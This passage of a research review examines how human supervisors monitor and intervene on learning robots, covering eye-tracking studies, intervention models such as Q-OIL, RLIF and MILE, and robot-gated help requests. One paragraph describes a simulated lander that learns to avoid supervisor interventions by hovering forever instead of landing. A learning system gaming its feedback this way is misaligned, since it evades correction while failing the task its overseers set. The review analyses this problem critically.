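For safety, knowing whether supervisors trust a robot too much would be more useful than knowing how much they trust it. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, tried to detect excessive trust from gaze. Ten people supervised simulated automation that tracked aircraft and other targets on a map and issued warnings about suspicious ones, which they accepted or rejected. The automation did not learn, but the researchers varied its reliability between blocks of 30 tasks, setting it at 50%, 70%, 80% or 90%.

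Participants rated their trust after every six tasks, 20 times in all. A mathematical model of how trust changes was used to estimate trust between ratings. Wang and colleagues then trained random forests, programs that combine the outputs of many decision trees, to recognise overtrust and undertrust from eye movements. They report that the method was effective, and that the duration of saccades and fixations and the ratio between them significantly influenced its assessments.

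There are good reasons to doubt that it would work as well with a learning robot. The researchers told participants how reliable the automation was before each session, whereas the supervisor of a learning robot has to estimate the robot's reliability and keep revising that estimate. The training data also came from only ten people, and the model had estimated many of the trust values. Trust is also difficult to compare with reliability, because a questionnaire score of 70 out of 100 doesn't necessarily mean that someone expects the automation to be right 70% of the time. A score below the reliability figure therefore isn't clear evidence of undertrust.

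### Watching a robot because it is hard to predict

People sometimes watch a robot closely because they can't tell how it will move. In *Eye-Tracking in Physical Human–Robot Interaction*, Upasani, Srinivasan and colleagues analysed data from 18 people who moved objects with a two-armed robot. Each person held the robot's wrists and, in virtual reality, had ten seconds to carry a plate with a loose ball on it to one of three towers without dropping the ball or hitting anything. In the harder condition, the researchers stiffened some joints in one arm so that the two arms no longer moved alike. The people learned during the experiment, but the robot's skill was fixed.

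In the harder condition, participants looked more at the robot's arms and less at the plate. They also succeeded less often and rated their workload higher on the NASA-TLX. With practice, they looked at the arms less and the plate more, and their workload ratings fell. Upasani and colleagues suggest that people rely on vision to control a robot until they have a good internal model of how it moves.

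Dwell share on the robot is therefore an ambiguous measure of trust, because the same increase could come from distrust or from unfamiliar movements. Frequent updates to a learning robot may also draw attention away from the task, since a supervisor may have to go back to watching the arm if a new policy moves it differently. However, Upasani and colleagues' participants were holding the robot, so the effect may be smaller for someone who only watches.

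Pupil size and stationary gaze entropy were the most useful measures of workload. Both rose in the harder condition and fell with practice, although pupil size did not fall steadily. Reliability was scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for measures that distinguish more consistently between people. Pupil size scored 0.68, stationary gaze entropy 0.44, the number of fixations 0.41 and gaze transition entropy only 0.17.

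A statistical model based on eye data classified trials as successes or failures with 71% accuracy and detected 70% of the failures, so a safety system with that performance would miss three in ten. Some of the eye data may also reflect people's reactions to a ball that had already fallen, because the data came from the same trials as the outcomes.

### Dividing attention between the robot and a screen

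Few studies report how the supervisor of a learning robot divides viewing time between the robot and its interface. Habibian and colleagues note that robot-learning systems have not widely adopted online measures such as gaze tracking. In Saran and colleagues' work, the teachers had no screen to look at. *I Can See it in Your Eyes* reports the shares of gaze that people gave to a robot, a screen and a tablet. Over the sessions, they looked less at an object of shared attention and more at one that only they attended to. However, they were playing a game with a social robot, which is a poor guide to how someone would watch a robot arm that might break something.

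A status display can be worth looking at because it provides information that the robot's movements don't. An arm reaching towards the middle of a table could be heading for any of several objects, and it may move just as smoothly when its policy's uncertainty is high. But a supervisor who is reading the display isn't watching the arm.

Habibian and colleagues tested this trade-off with a robot that really learned. Twelve people taught an arm to assemble a simple chair by physically correcting its movements, and the arm retrained on the corrections using HG-DAgger. Each person worked under three conditions. In the first, they could judge the robot only by its movements. In the second, a monitor beside the robot showed the points it planned to reach as coloured spheres, green if it was confident and red if it was unsure. In the third, an augmented-reality headset overlaid the markers on the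 real workspace, and an inflatable wristband squeezed the person's wrist when the arm approached a point it was unsure about.

Without a display, participants misread what the robot was trying to do in 35% of trials. One participant moved the arm to the right-most chair leg when the robot had been reaching for the left-most. With either display, participants always corrected the step the robot was attempting. After teaching, the robot's position errors were highest without a display, lower with the monitor, and lowest with the headset and wristband.

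One participant complained that the monitor meant having to "take my eyes off of the robot". Several still preferred it because the headset was heavy and uncomfortable. The researchers didn't track anyone's gaze, so it is unknown how much the monitor drew people's eyes away from the robot. They also tested the headset and wristband only together, so it is unclear whether the advantage came from putting the markers in the workspace or from a warning that people could feel without looking.

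Participants' trust in the robot did not exactly match its accuracy. They trusted it significantly more with the monitor than with no display. With the headset and wristband, the robot ended up the most accurate, but the increase in trust over no display was not statistically significant. With 12 participants, this could easily be chance. An uncomfortable headset may also have lowered people's opinion of the robot.

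The robot's confidence came from several copies of its policy, each with different random starting values. A sphere turned red if the copies disagreed beyond a set threshold, so a green sphere meant only that they agreed. If all the copies had learned the same mistake, green spheres would have reassured the supervisor just when the arm needed watching.

Augmented reality also makes gaze harder to measure. When a marker floats over the gripper, an eye tracker may count time spent reading the marker as time spent watching the robot. The robot's share of dwell time would then rise even though the person saw no more of what the gripper was doing.

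### The same dwell share with different results

How much a screen interferes with supervision depends on how long each glance at it lasts, as well as the total time spent looking at it. Suppose a supervisor alternates between watching the screen and the robot, and has to catch any error within 3 seconds. Errors begin at random moments, remain visible, and are obvious to anyone looking at the robot.

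A supervisor who alternates between 6 seconds on the screen and 4 on the robot has the same 40% dwell share on the robot as one who alternates between 3 seconds and 2, but misses more errors. In the longer cycle, an error that begins in the first 3 seconds of a screen glance goes unseen for more than 3 seconds, which is too long. Those first 3 seconds are 30% of the 10-second cycle, so the supervisor misses 30% of errors. In the shorter cycle, no error goes unseen for more than 3 seconds, so the supervisor misses none.

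In general, with *s* seconds on the screen, *r* seconds on the robot and *d* seconds in which to see an error, the share missed is

(*s* − *d*) / (*s* + *r*) if *s* is greater than *d*, and zero otherwise.

The last column of the table allows one second to reach for the controls, which leaves only 2 seconds to see the error.

| Screen glance | Robot glance | Dwell share on robot | Errors missed | Errors missed if acting takes 1 second |
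|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 4 seconds | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| 3 seconds | 2 seconds | 40% | 0% | 20% |

The shorter cycle doubles the number of gaze shifts from 12 to 24 a minute, and 3 seconds may be too short to make sense of a complicated display. Supervisors can also look at an error without noticing it. A supervisor who overlooked one in five errors in plain view would still miss 20% with the shorter cycle, even before allowing any time to act.

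Dwell share alone would therefore not distinguish a safe supervisor from an unsafe one. The longest time a supervisor looks away from the robot would be a better safety measure. *Eyes on the Game* (2024) provides some evidence that averages discard useful information. It used gaze and gameplay data from Overcooked to predict players' trust, skill and intentions, and found that aggregating gaze data can substantially reduce its predictive power. The study looked at game players rather than supervisors of a learning robot, but the loss of timing information would matter for both.

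### Asking people why they looked

Zhou and colleagues built Attune, a tool that prompts operators to explain their gaze shifts. Twelve people without relevant expertise each watched eight minutes of recorded video of two robots working in a kitchen, living room or hallway. Each robot had three camera feeds. Because the video was recorded, participants couldn't intervene and the robots didn't learn from them.

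Attune selected gaze shifts from the last five minutes, normally only those with at least 100 milliseconds of looking both before and after. Participants replayed these moments and explained why they had left one view and why they had gone to the other. A language model then grouped the explanations into patterns for the participants to check.

To find out which robot activities attracted attention, Zhou and colleagues calculated

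attraction score = share of gaze shifts that arrive during an activity / share of time the activity takes up.

An action's score is its share of attention shifts towards the robot divided by its share of session time, so if gripping takes up 10% of the session but 20% of the shifts happen during it, it scores 2. Fine movements of the arm and gripper scored above 1, while driving and standing idle scored below 1. Participants agreed only modestly on which actions drew the most attention (0.24 on a scale from 0, no agreement, to 1, complete agreement). Agreement was higher among those who watched the same type of scene, at 0.54 to 0.70. A single layout based on the average operator could therefore suit some people and tasks badly.

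One participant described getting bored when a robot was stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to discover a new object. This is worrying because a stuck robot may be the one that most needs help. In SEEV terms, it has low salience and the supervisor expects little to happen, but the value of looking is high. A learning arm that repeats a useless movement could lose its supervisor's attention in the same way and fill its training data with unproductive steps.

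The participants' explanations may not be accurate. One participant couldn't tell whether the replay had helped them remember or made them "fake remember". Zhou and colleagues asked participants to speak aloud to the robots to keep the participants engaged, which may have changed where they looked. The explanations are more useful for suggesting how to design an interface than for proving what caused a particular shift in attention.

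### Interfaces and robots that allow for inattention

An interface could highlight whatever the supervisor has overlooked. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, used reinforcement learning to train such an interface for a person overseeing four simulated delivery drones, which did not themselves learn. The display had eight readings per drone, including battery level, wind and whether the rotors worked.

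At each time step, a model of visual attention predicted where the person would probably look, and the simulation picked one reading accordingly. The simulated person then knew the current value of that reading, while their knowledge of the others gradually went out of date. The interface lost points for every difference between the person's beliefs and the true values, with larger penalties for important readings. It also lost 500 points for every highlight at every time step.

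The size of this penalty determines when a highlight is worthwhile. Each step in which the person wrongly believes that a rotor works subtracts 100 points. If a one-step highlight makes the person look, and future points count as much as present ones, the highlight is worthwhile only if it prevents more than five such steps. Brief or unimportant gaps in knowledge therefore don't justify an interruption.

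In one example, a drone encountered dangerous wind while its rotor was recovering, and the interface highlighted the rotor. The simulated person looked at the wind reading and then at the rotor. The interface then removed the highlight and did not highlight the wind reading, because the person already knew about the wind. A simple rule might have kept highlighting both. But the trained interface also missed some situations where highlighting would probably have helped, and Klößner and colleagues have not yet tested it with real users.

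The simulation assumes that supervisors are aware of whatever they look at. With a real supervisor, the interface could remove a warning after the person glanced over while thinking about something else. SPARC has a similar problem, except that it treats silence, rather than a glance, as evidence that all is well.

Gaze can also improve a robot's training directly. *GazeAct* (2026) recorded where people looked while controlling a robot remotely, and trained policies to give more weight to those parts of the image. Policies trained with human gaze had higher success on every task than those trained with artificial gaze targets, including targets that favoured the centre of the image. A supervisor's gaze during a takeover might therefore be useful training data, though it would not show how well they were watching beforehand.

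Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) proposed a method for robots whose teachers are sometimes inattentive. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, cites it under the name "active attention-modified policy shaping". Policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, treats a person's feedback as evidence about whether an action is right, and not as a reward. If people have approved an action *n* more times than they have rejected it, and each judgement is correct with probability *C*, then

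P(action is right) = *C*ⁿ / (*C*ⁿ + (1 − *C*)ⁿ).

With two more approvals than rejections, the probability is about 0.99 if *C* is 0.9, but only 0.69 if *C* is 0.6. A robot that assumes its teacher is always attentive will therefore greatly overestimate this probability when the teacher is distracted. Lowering *C* when the teacher looks away could correct for this. Basic policy shaping also avoids SPARC's problem with silence, because it doesn't count a lack of feedback as approval.

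A robot still needs some way to judge whether its teacher is paying attention. If it relied on gaze alone, it would give full weight to a teacher who stared at the arm while thinking about something else, and too little to one who heard a part drop and pressed the reject button without looking up.

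## Records of the interventions people make while a robot trains

Training logs record what a supervisor did, regardless of where they were looking or how much trust in the robot they would have reported. For each time step, a typical log contains the robot's situation, the action it chose and, if a person had taken over, that person's action. Researchers can use this data to work out whether the robot was in trouble when the person intervened and whether the intervention helped. Collecting such logs is slow and expensive, so designers of learning methods mostly test their methods on simulated supervisors, which are programs that intervene according to a formula.

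*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compared such formulas with the behaviour of real people. Eight people familiar with operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three pick-and-place and assembly tasks. They watched two camera views on a screen and took over with a SpaceMouse. The arm actually learned, using the same method as the memory-card robot. The 24 training runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 time steps. People controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps, or roughly 20%.

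### Stalled progress or a single bad action

Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge how well the robot was doing at each step. A situation has a high value if success is close. With a reward of 1 for success and a discount of 0.99 per step, a situation *n* steps from success has a value of about 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.90 at 10 steps and 0.61 at 50.

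The robot's action compared about equally well with the best available one whether or not the person intervened, which suggests that people were not reacting to single bad actions. The preceding steps did differ, in that the value had typically levelled off or fallen before a takeover. This pattern held for every participant and every task.

Reaction time could explain part of this, because someone who notices a bad action needs a moment to move the controller, and by then the robot may be doing something ordinary. The instructions may also matter. According to the description of the procedure, participants intervened when they judged the robot's behaviour "unsuccessful or making insufficient progress". If the researchers told them to do this, the result partly shows that they followed instructions.

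### A rule based on progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding into a rule for simulated supervisors:

P(intervene) = α if (value now − value *k* steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise.

They fitted one set of parameter values for all participants and tasks: *k* = 9, δ = −0.158 and α = 0.599. β is the probability of an intervention without a large enough loss of progress.

Suppose the value was 0.70 nine steps ago, when the arm was about 35 steps from success. The arm then drops the object and the value falls to 0.50. The change is −0.20, which is below δ, so the simulated supervisor intervenes with probability 0.599. If the value had fallen only to 0.60, the change of −0.10 would not have been below δ.

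An arm that stands still for nine steps doesn't meet the condition either, because its value hasn't changed. With a negative δ, the rule detects setbacks rather than the stalled progress that Teegavarapu and colleagues describe. Starting from 0.70, the value has to fall below 0.542 within nine steps, which is like going from 35 steps away from success to about 61. The fitted rule therefore doesn't reproduce reactions to plateaus, though the logs may well include them.

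The paper compares the rule's predictions with those of two other rules on held-out human data. The table converts the published rates into counts per 1,000 time steps. People intervened in about 84 of those steps.

| Rule | Steps flagged | Interventions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of progress | 290 | 51 | 239 |
| Single bad action | 331 | 38 | 293 |
| Random, at the human rate | 84 | 7 | 77 |

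The progress rule is the best of the three, but most of its alarms are false. People intervened at only 17.5% of the steps it flagged, which is hard to reconcile with an α of 0.599. (The rate of 84 per 1,000 is also well below the 20% for the whole data set, so the test may have counted interventions differently.)

The comparison probably also overstates how well the progress rule performs. Teegavarapu and colleagues tried many combinations of *k* and δ and kept the one that best predicted held-out human data. They describe the test data in the same words, so the two sets may not be separate. Even if they are, the rule was tuned on the same kind of data it had to predict.

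In a further test of whether the rule leads to the right conclusions about learning methods, four people supervised six methods on two tasks, and simulated supervisors then did the same. When the simulated supervisors followed the progress rule, the six methods came out in the same order of final success as with real people, which would happen by chance once in 720 times. The rule is therefore useful for comparing methods, even though it predicts individual interventions poorly.

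### How good the corrections were

The human's action had a higher value than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. The participant at the bottom of that range did little better than chance, at least when each step is judged separately.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also compared the estimated time to success after each human action with the estimated time after the best action in the same situation. The ratio averaged 3.16 for interventions and 1.91 for demonstrations. Measured from start to finish, 83.0% of takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30.1% left the robot further from success.

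These figures may make the supervisors look worse than they were. The ratio is very sensitive to the distance from success. An action that adds 10 steps scores 3 if success was 5 steps away, but only 1.2 if it was 50 steps away. People also tend to take over in awkward situations that a good reference policy seldom gets into, so its estimates are probably least reliable there. A person's strategy may also differ from the reference policy's, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues think such differences explain why people's corrections diverged from what the robot eventually learned.

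Their learning method, Q-OIL, therefore treats corrections as hints about where to explore. It adds a small bonus to the reward for each step under human control. Because reinforcement learning passes value back to earlier steps, this bonus could easily raise the estimated value of the mistake that led to a takeover. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two estimates of value. One uses only the task reward and passes value backwards, while the other adds the bonus for the current step and guides the policy.

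On a real two-armed robot, the learning method greatly affected how much the supervisor had to do. While the robot learned to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, the supervisor took over 17 times with Q-OIL and 36 times with the best earlier method. Interventions took up 18.1% and 25.2% of time steps, and the final success rates were 50% and 0%, respectively. A researcher who saw only the intervention rates might have concluded that the Q-OIL supervisor trusted the robot more. Teegavarapu and colleagues report no ratings of trust or workload, so readers cannot check whether the participants who intervened more also trusted the robot less.

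### Comparing actions or expectations

The single-bad-action rule comes from Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*. Their simulated supervisor compares the robot's action with their own:

P(intervene) = β if value of own action > value of robot's action + δ, and 1 − β otherwise.

Here β is close to 1, typically 0.95, and a supervisor with a smaller δ intervenes more readily. The model treats judging an action separately from performing one, which allows for a supervisor who can recognize a mistake but not correct it well. Luo, Dong and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car would learn little by copying the braking and would do better to avoid situations in which someone has to brake. RLIF therefore gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to steps that don't lead directly to one.

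The formula is odd as a description of people, because with β at 0.95 the supervisor interrupts even a flawless robot at 5% of time steps. Only about 8% of 50-step attempts would go uninterrupted. Luo, Dong and colleagues accept that the model may not fully represent human behaviour, and they tested RLIF with a person supervising a real arm. The arm learned to insert a peg with 100% success in about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success. The method can evidently learn from a real person's timing, but this doesn't show that the person followed the formula.

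A supervisor of a moving robot usually has to decide before seeing its next action. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, therefore replace the robot's actual action with the one the person expects:

P(intervene) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − *c*).

The normal distribution function Φ turns the result into a probability, as S did in the trust models. The constant *c* stands for the effort of intervening. Suppose the supervisor's own action is worth 3 and *c* is 1. A supervisor who expects the robot's action to be worth 1 will intervene with probability 0.84, while one who expects it to be worth 2.5 will intervene with probability 0.31. The robot's actual next action does not affect either probability.

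This lets the model represent overtrust, because a supervisor who expects too much of the robot will leave it alone just before it fails. Trust-based models also describe how past successes and failures build up such an expectation. The model could represent overload through *c*, if taking over takes more effort when the supervisor is busy. But Korkmaz and Bıyık set *c* by hand for each task and assume that people's expectations are accurate, so they have not tested either possibility.

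To test how well the model predicts interventions, ten people supervised a real robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole. They had already watched three attempts by its initial policy. The robot really learned during the study, retraining once in one session, after five attempts, and five times in the other, after every two attempts. Participants had no instructions about how often to intervene, and their intervention rate was around 30–40% throughout, apparently as a share of time steps.

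MILE predicted the interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. It also did better than a rule that always predicts no intervention, which would be right 60–70% of the time at those intervention rates. Participants rated the robot's performance and their satisfaction with it, but not their trust or workload. The intervention rate stayed steady, whereas the memory-card supervisor's fell to zero, but ten attempts may be too few for such a decline to appear.

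The held-out comparison in *Q-OIL* did not include MILE, so it is unclear which model describes people best. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that MILE, their model, uses only the current situation, whereas people may wait to see whether a robot recovers. Both accounts could be partly right, since several steps of lost progress may lower a person's expectations of the robot's next action, which may then lead them to take over.

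### Novices step in early

The participants in the *Q-OIL* logs already knew how to operate a robot remotely, and less experienced supervisors may behave differently. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate experience and five experienced operators. Each watched a simulated tracked vehicle explore four tunnel systems. The researchers had recorded the vehicle's behaviour in advance, so it didn't learn.

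In each tunnel system, the vehicle eventually reached a planned point of failure, such as a narrow passage where it got stuck. Participants could intervene once by placing a waypoint for it to drive to, which ended the trial. The researchers timed each intervention relative to the moment when the vehicle had been stuck at the failure point for 10 seconds. They then continued the simulation from the waypoint to see how much more of the tunnel the vehicle would explore.

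Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups, whose interventions came closer to the planned failures. Participants' comments suggest that novices reacted to obvious signs, such as a vehicle stopped near a wall, while more experienced people gave it time to recover. One intermediate participant reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds because the vehicle sometimes freed itself in that time. This fits a model based on recent progress better than one based on single actions.

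The designers chose the baseline themselves, so intervening close to it isn't necessarily better. The area explored afterwards is a more useful measure. Intermediate and experienced operators improved on what the vehicle did alone, but novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel system the vehicle did better without any human help. Late in that mission it chose a tunnel it had already explored, though it wasn't stuck, and few people noticed. The analysis appears to treat each person's four interventions as independent, and there were only five experienced operators, so the differences between groups are less certain than the p-values indicate.

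Novices were nevertheless confident. Among the 19 people who gave ratings, novices' confidence averaged 7.0 out of 10, compared with 4.2 for intermediates and 6.8 for experienced operators. A learning program that gave more weight to confident supervisors would therefore learn a lot from people whose interventions, on average, hadn't helped. Early interventions may also deprive a learning robot of practice, an effect this experiment couldn't measure.

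### What a robot learns from silence

People left the robot alone for about 80% of the steps in the *Q-OIL* logs. Expert Intervention Learning (Spencer et al., 2020), like SPARC, learns from such steps. According to *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025), the method imitates the actions people didn't challenge and lowers the value of the ones they interrupted.

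A mistake often happens some time before the supervisor reacts to it. If someone takes over after nine steps of lost progress, the action that caused the trouble will be among those the supervisor let pass. Expert Intervention Learning therefore needs a carefully tuned setting for how many steps before an intervention count as having led to it. If the setting covers too few steps, the robot will imitate its own mistake, and if it covers too many, the robot will lose good examples.

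Peng and colleagues regard unchallenged actions as compatible with what people want, but their method, PVP4Real, does not train the robot to imitate those actions. It pushes the value of human actions towards +1 and the value of interrupted actions towards −1. Unchallenged actions have no such target, and their value comes from the situations they lead to. Using PVP4Real, a wheeled delivery robot learned to navigate a corridor from camera images in 15 minutes, including about seven minutes of human supervision.

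| Method | Treatment of steps without an intervention |
|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Ignores them |
| SPARC | Gives a positive reward |
| Expert Intervention Learning | Imitates them, unless they led to a later intervention |
| RLIF | Gives a reward of 0, the highest available |
| MILE | Treats them as evidence that the expected action was good enough |
| PVP4Real | Infers their value from what follows |

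A supervisor's silence can mislead a robot even when the supervisor is fully attentive. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives the example of a lander that avoids interventions by never approaching the ground. Under RLIF's reward, a lander that hovers forever scores 0 at every step, the same as one that lands perfectly. A supervisor who intervened when the lander stopped making progress would solve this problem, but one who lost interest in a stuck robot, as a participant in the Attune study described doing, would teach the lander to hover.

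### Errors that supervisors miss

The reliability of silence depends on how many errors the robot makes and how many of them the supervisor catches. If *b* is the share of actions that are bad and *c* is now the share of bad actions that the supervisor catches, then

share of unchallenged actions that are bad = *b*(1 − *c*) / (*b*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *b*),

assuming that the supervisor never interrupts a good action. Suppose that 20% of actions are bad. If the supervisor catches 90% of them, 2.4% of the unchallenged actions are bad (2 out of every 82). If the supervisor catches only half, 11.1% are bad (10 out of every 90).

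As the robot improves, a lack of intervention becomes a more reliable sign that an action was good, even if the supervisor pays less attention. When only 5% of actions are bad and the supervisor catches half of them, 2.6% of unchallenged actions are bad, about the same as for the attentive supervisor of the worse robot. But the robot then gets no correction for half of its remaining errors.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, measured how reliable real supervisors' silence is. Sixty people watched an arm place 64 coloured shapes in matching holes and could push it towards a different hole. The researchers told them that the arm was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded. The arm was actually following a script in which, without help, it would fail 75% of the time for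 half the participants and 25% for the others.

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, people corrected the better robot earlier than the worse one, except when its movements disguised where it was heading. The researchers had expected people to trust the better robot more and so wait longer. People also interrupted 9.8% of the attempts in which the better robot would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the worse robot. The researchers suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Trust may still affect when people intervene.

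The paper also concludes that people missed more of the worse robot's failures, but two of its measures appear to have swapped labels. It reports that people missed 11.3% of the worse robot's failures, and that failures made up 4.1% of the trials they left alone. The worse robot was due to fail 48 times per person and succeed 16 times. Missing 11.3% of the failures would leave about five failures among 21 unchallenged trials, which is 26% and not 4.1%. Swapping the labels makes the figures consistent:

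| | Worse robot | Better robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people missed | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Unchallenged trials that were failures | 11.3% | 2.8% |

This reading of the results reverses the paper's conclusion. People missed a larger share of the better robot's failures, as if they trusted it too much. The difference was modest (p = 0.022) and no longer significant when the researchers left out the first eight trials, so people may just have needed practice at spotting rarer failures. Silence was still a less reliable sign of success with the worse robot, because that robot had three times as many failures.

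Missed errors and badly timed interventions can badly impair a robot's learning. Luo, Dong and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker with supervisors who differed in how well they judged its actions. Even with a supervisor who was poor at controlling it but judged its actions well, the walker scored 103, where 100 is expert level. The score was 67 when the supervisor's judgement was mediocre and 34 when it was bad.

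Overtrust and overload could both cause supervisors to miss errors, but researchers have tested only parts of that link. The 1993 complacency experiment linked missed failures to the automation's constant reliability and to competing tasks, but the automation did not learn. The walker did learn, but its supervisors were programs, so trust and competing tasks played no part. Wang and colleagues gave participants questionnaires on trust and workload but don't report whether those with higher scores missed more failures. None of these studies gave a learning robot's supervisor a secondary task, counted the errors the supervisor missed and then tested the policy the robot had learned.

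## Experiments on help requests and the supervisor's workload

A supervisor with another job to do may miss fewer errors if the robot asks for help when it needs it. In short experiments, these requests usually lowered workload as long as they weren't too frequent. There is less evidence that they improve interventions, and very little of it comes from busy people supervising robots that were actually learning.

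### How many robots one person can serve

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used two quantities to work out how far one person's attention can stretch. Neglect time is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to bring it back up. The fan-out, or number of identical robots that one person can serve, is at most

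fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a robot runs unattended for 60 seconds and an intervention takes 20, the person can help three other robots while the first one runs, so the fan-out is 4. If learning raises the neglect time to 180 seconds, the fan-out rises to 10. But each context switch also takes time, because the person has to stop other work, find the right controls and see what the robot is doing. If that adds 10 seconds, each intervention takes 30 seconds and the fan-out drops to 7.

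A robot's remaining failures may also be harder to fix once it has learned to avoid the easy ones. If the average intervention grew from 20 seconds to 60, and switching took another 10, the fan-out would be 180/70 + 1, or about 3.6. The supervisor could then handle only three robots, the same number as before the robots learned anything (60/30 + 1 = 3).

When the robots in a fleet differ, each one must be able to run unattended for as long as the person needs to help all the others. Suppose two experienced robots can run unattended for 180 seconds and a beginner for 30, and each needs 20 seconds of help. Helping the two experienced robots takes 40 seconds, which is too long to leave the beginner alone. One robot early in its training can therefore limit the size of the fleet.

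The formula gives an upper limit because it leaves the person no spare time. Four robots that each run for 60 seconds and then need 20 seconds of help take up all of the person's time in an 80-second cycle, and they avoid waiting only if they take turns perfectly. If both times vary randomly around these averages, following exponential distributions, a standard queueing model predicts that a robot will wait an average of about 21 seconds each time it calls for help.

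Crandall and colleagues tested predictions based on these quantities with 24 people, who each guided three simulated robots of fixed skill through mazes. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes, people whose robots needed a lot of attention finished sooner than predicted, because they stationed the robots in different areas and ignored any that had no goal nearby. This strategy is sensible for collecting goals, but it would train robots poorly because the ignored ones get no corrections.

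### Rules for calling the supervisor

Early robot-gated methods differ in what triggers a help request and when the robot takes back control. Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger trains a classifier to predict whether the policy's next action will differ from the human's by more than a threshold. If the classifier predicts that it will, the human takes control until the prediction changes. When the difference stays near the threshold, control can pass back and forth every few steps.

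Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, kept the rule for calling the human but made it harder for the robot to take control back. While the human steers, the program compares the human's actions with those the policy would have chosen, and it returns control only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. For example, the robot might call when the predicted difference reaches 10 but resume only when the actual difference is below 3. A difference that wavers between 8 and 12 then leads to one long takeover instead of several short ones.

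The benefit depends on how much time a switch takes. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

burden = *L* × number of switches + number of human actions,

where *L* is the time for one switch, measured in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 switches and cost 20*L* + 20. Two takeovers of ten actions each cost only 4*L* + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the burdens are 120 and 40, even though the person steers for 20 actions in both cases.

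In three simulations in which the robots learned, LazyDAgger needed 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger on average, but the supervisor was a program. Hoque and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot that smoothed and folded fabric, with its policy fixed during the test. The robot succeeded in eight of ten trials with 21 switches under LazyDAgger's rules, compared with two successes and 53 switches under SafeDAgger's. The person performed more actions under LazyDAgger (43 compared with 34), so the saving came entirely from switching less often.

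*ThriftyDAgger* calls the human when a situation is novel or risky. To estimate novelty, the program trains five copies of the policy on different samples of the data and measures how much their actions disagree. Risk is one minus the estimated chance of completing the task. A situation can be familiar but still risky, for example when a robot is threading a ring over a cylinder and the ring jams against the side, as it has many times before.

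The user sets a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the program sets each threshold at the level that only 1% of earlier situations exceeded. When a simulated robot learned the ring task this way, its final policy succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 when the human chose when to intervene. The researchers conclude that the robot's requests were as informative as the interventions an expert would choose. But the human also steered for 4,153 steps after the initial demonstrations, compared with 1,705 when the human chose. The policy may have learned more simply because it had 2.4 times as many corrections to copy.

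Under LazyDAgger's definition of burden, these requests would burden the supervisor less than human gating only if a switch took longer than about 31 actions. However, the definition counts only switching and steering, and under human gating the person also had to watch all 10,000 steps of training. Such a measure can therefore make human gating look much easier than it is.

### Three robots and a memory game

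In the *ThriftyDAgger* user study, ten people supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. They played the card game only under robot gating, where a chime signalled each request for help. If several robots were waiting, people helped them in the order of their requests. Each person used all four methods in random order, for 350 time steps per method.

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Card pairs found | Robot successes |
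|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (human-gated) | 10.6 | 198 | No game | 5.1 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 | 9.2 |

Participants rated mental demand and frustration, two of the six NASA-TLX scales, from 1 to 5. Both were lower with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger. Robot gating therefore didn't reduce workload by itself. SafeDAgger interrupted people so often that they made little progress in the game, and they felt it kept asking for help in similar situations. Under HG-DAgger, they found it hard to follow three robots at once, even though they had no other task.

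Fan-out helps explain why SafeDAgger was so frustrating. Its robots ran for about 32 steps between interventions, and each intervention took about 11, which gives a fan-out of 4. With ThriftyDAgger the averages were about 100 and 23 steps, for a fan-out of 5.4. If switching added ten steps to each intervention, the fan-outs would be 2.5 and 4.1, and SafeDAgger's three robots would be too many for one person. Each robot also spent an average of 38 of its 350 steps waiting with SafeDAgger and 26 with ThriftyDAgger.

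Interventions with LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger were about equally long, but the robots succeeded almost twice as often with ThriftyDAgger. This suggests that the robots using ThriftyDAgger requested help at better moments. The evidence on workload is weaker, since only ten people took part and they gave their ratings from memory after trying all four methods. The researchers also don't state whether they retrained the policies during the user study, so the robots' skill may have stayed fixed throughout.

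### Learning when a human would intervene

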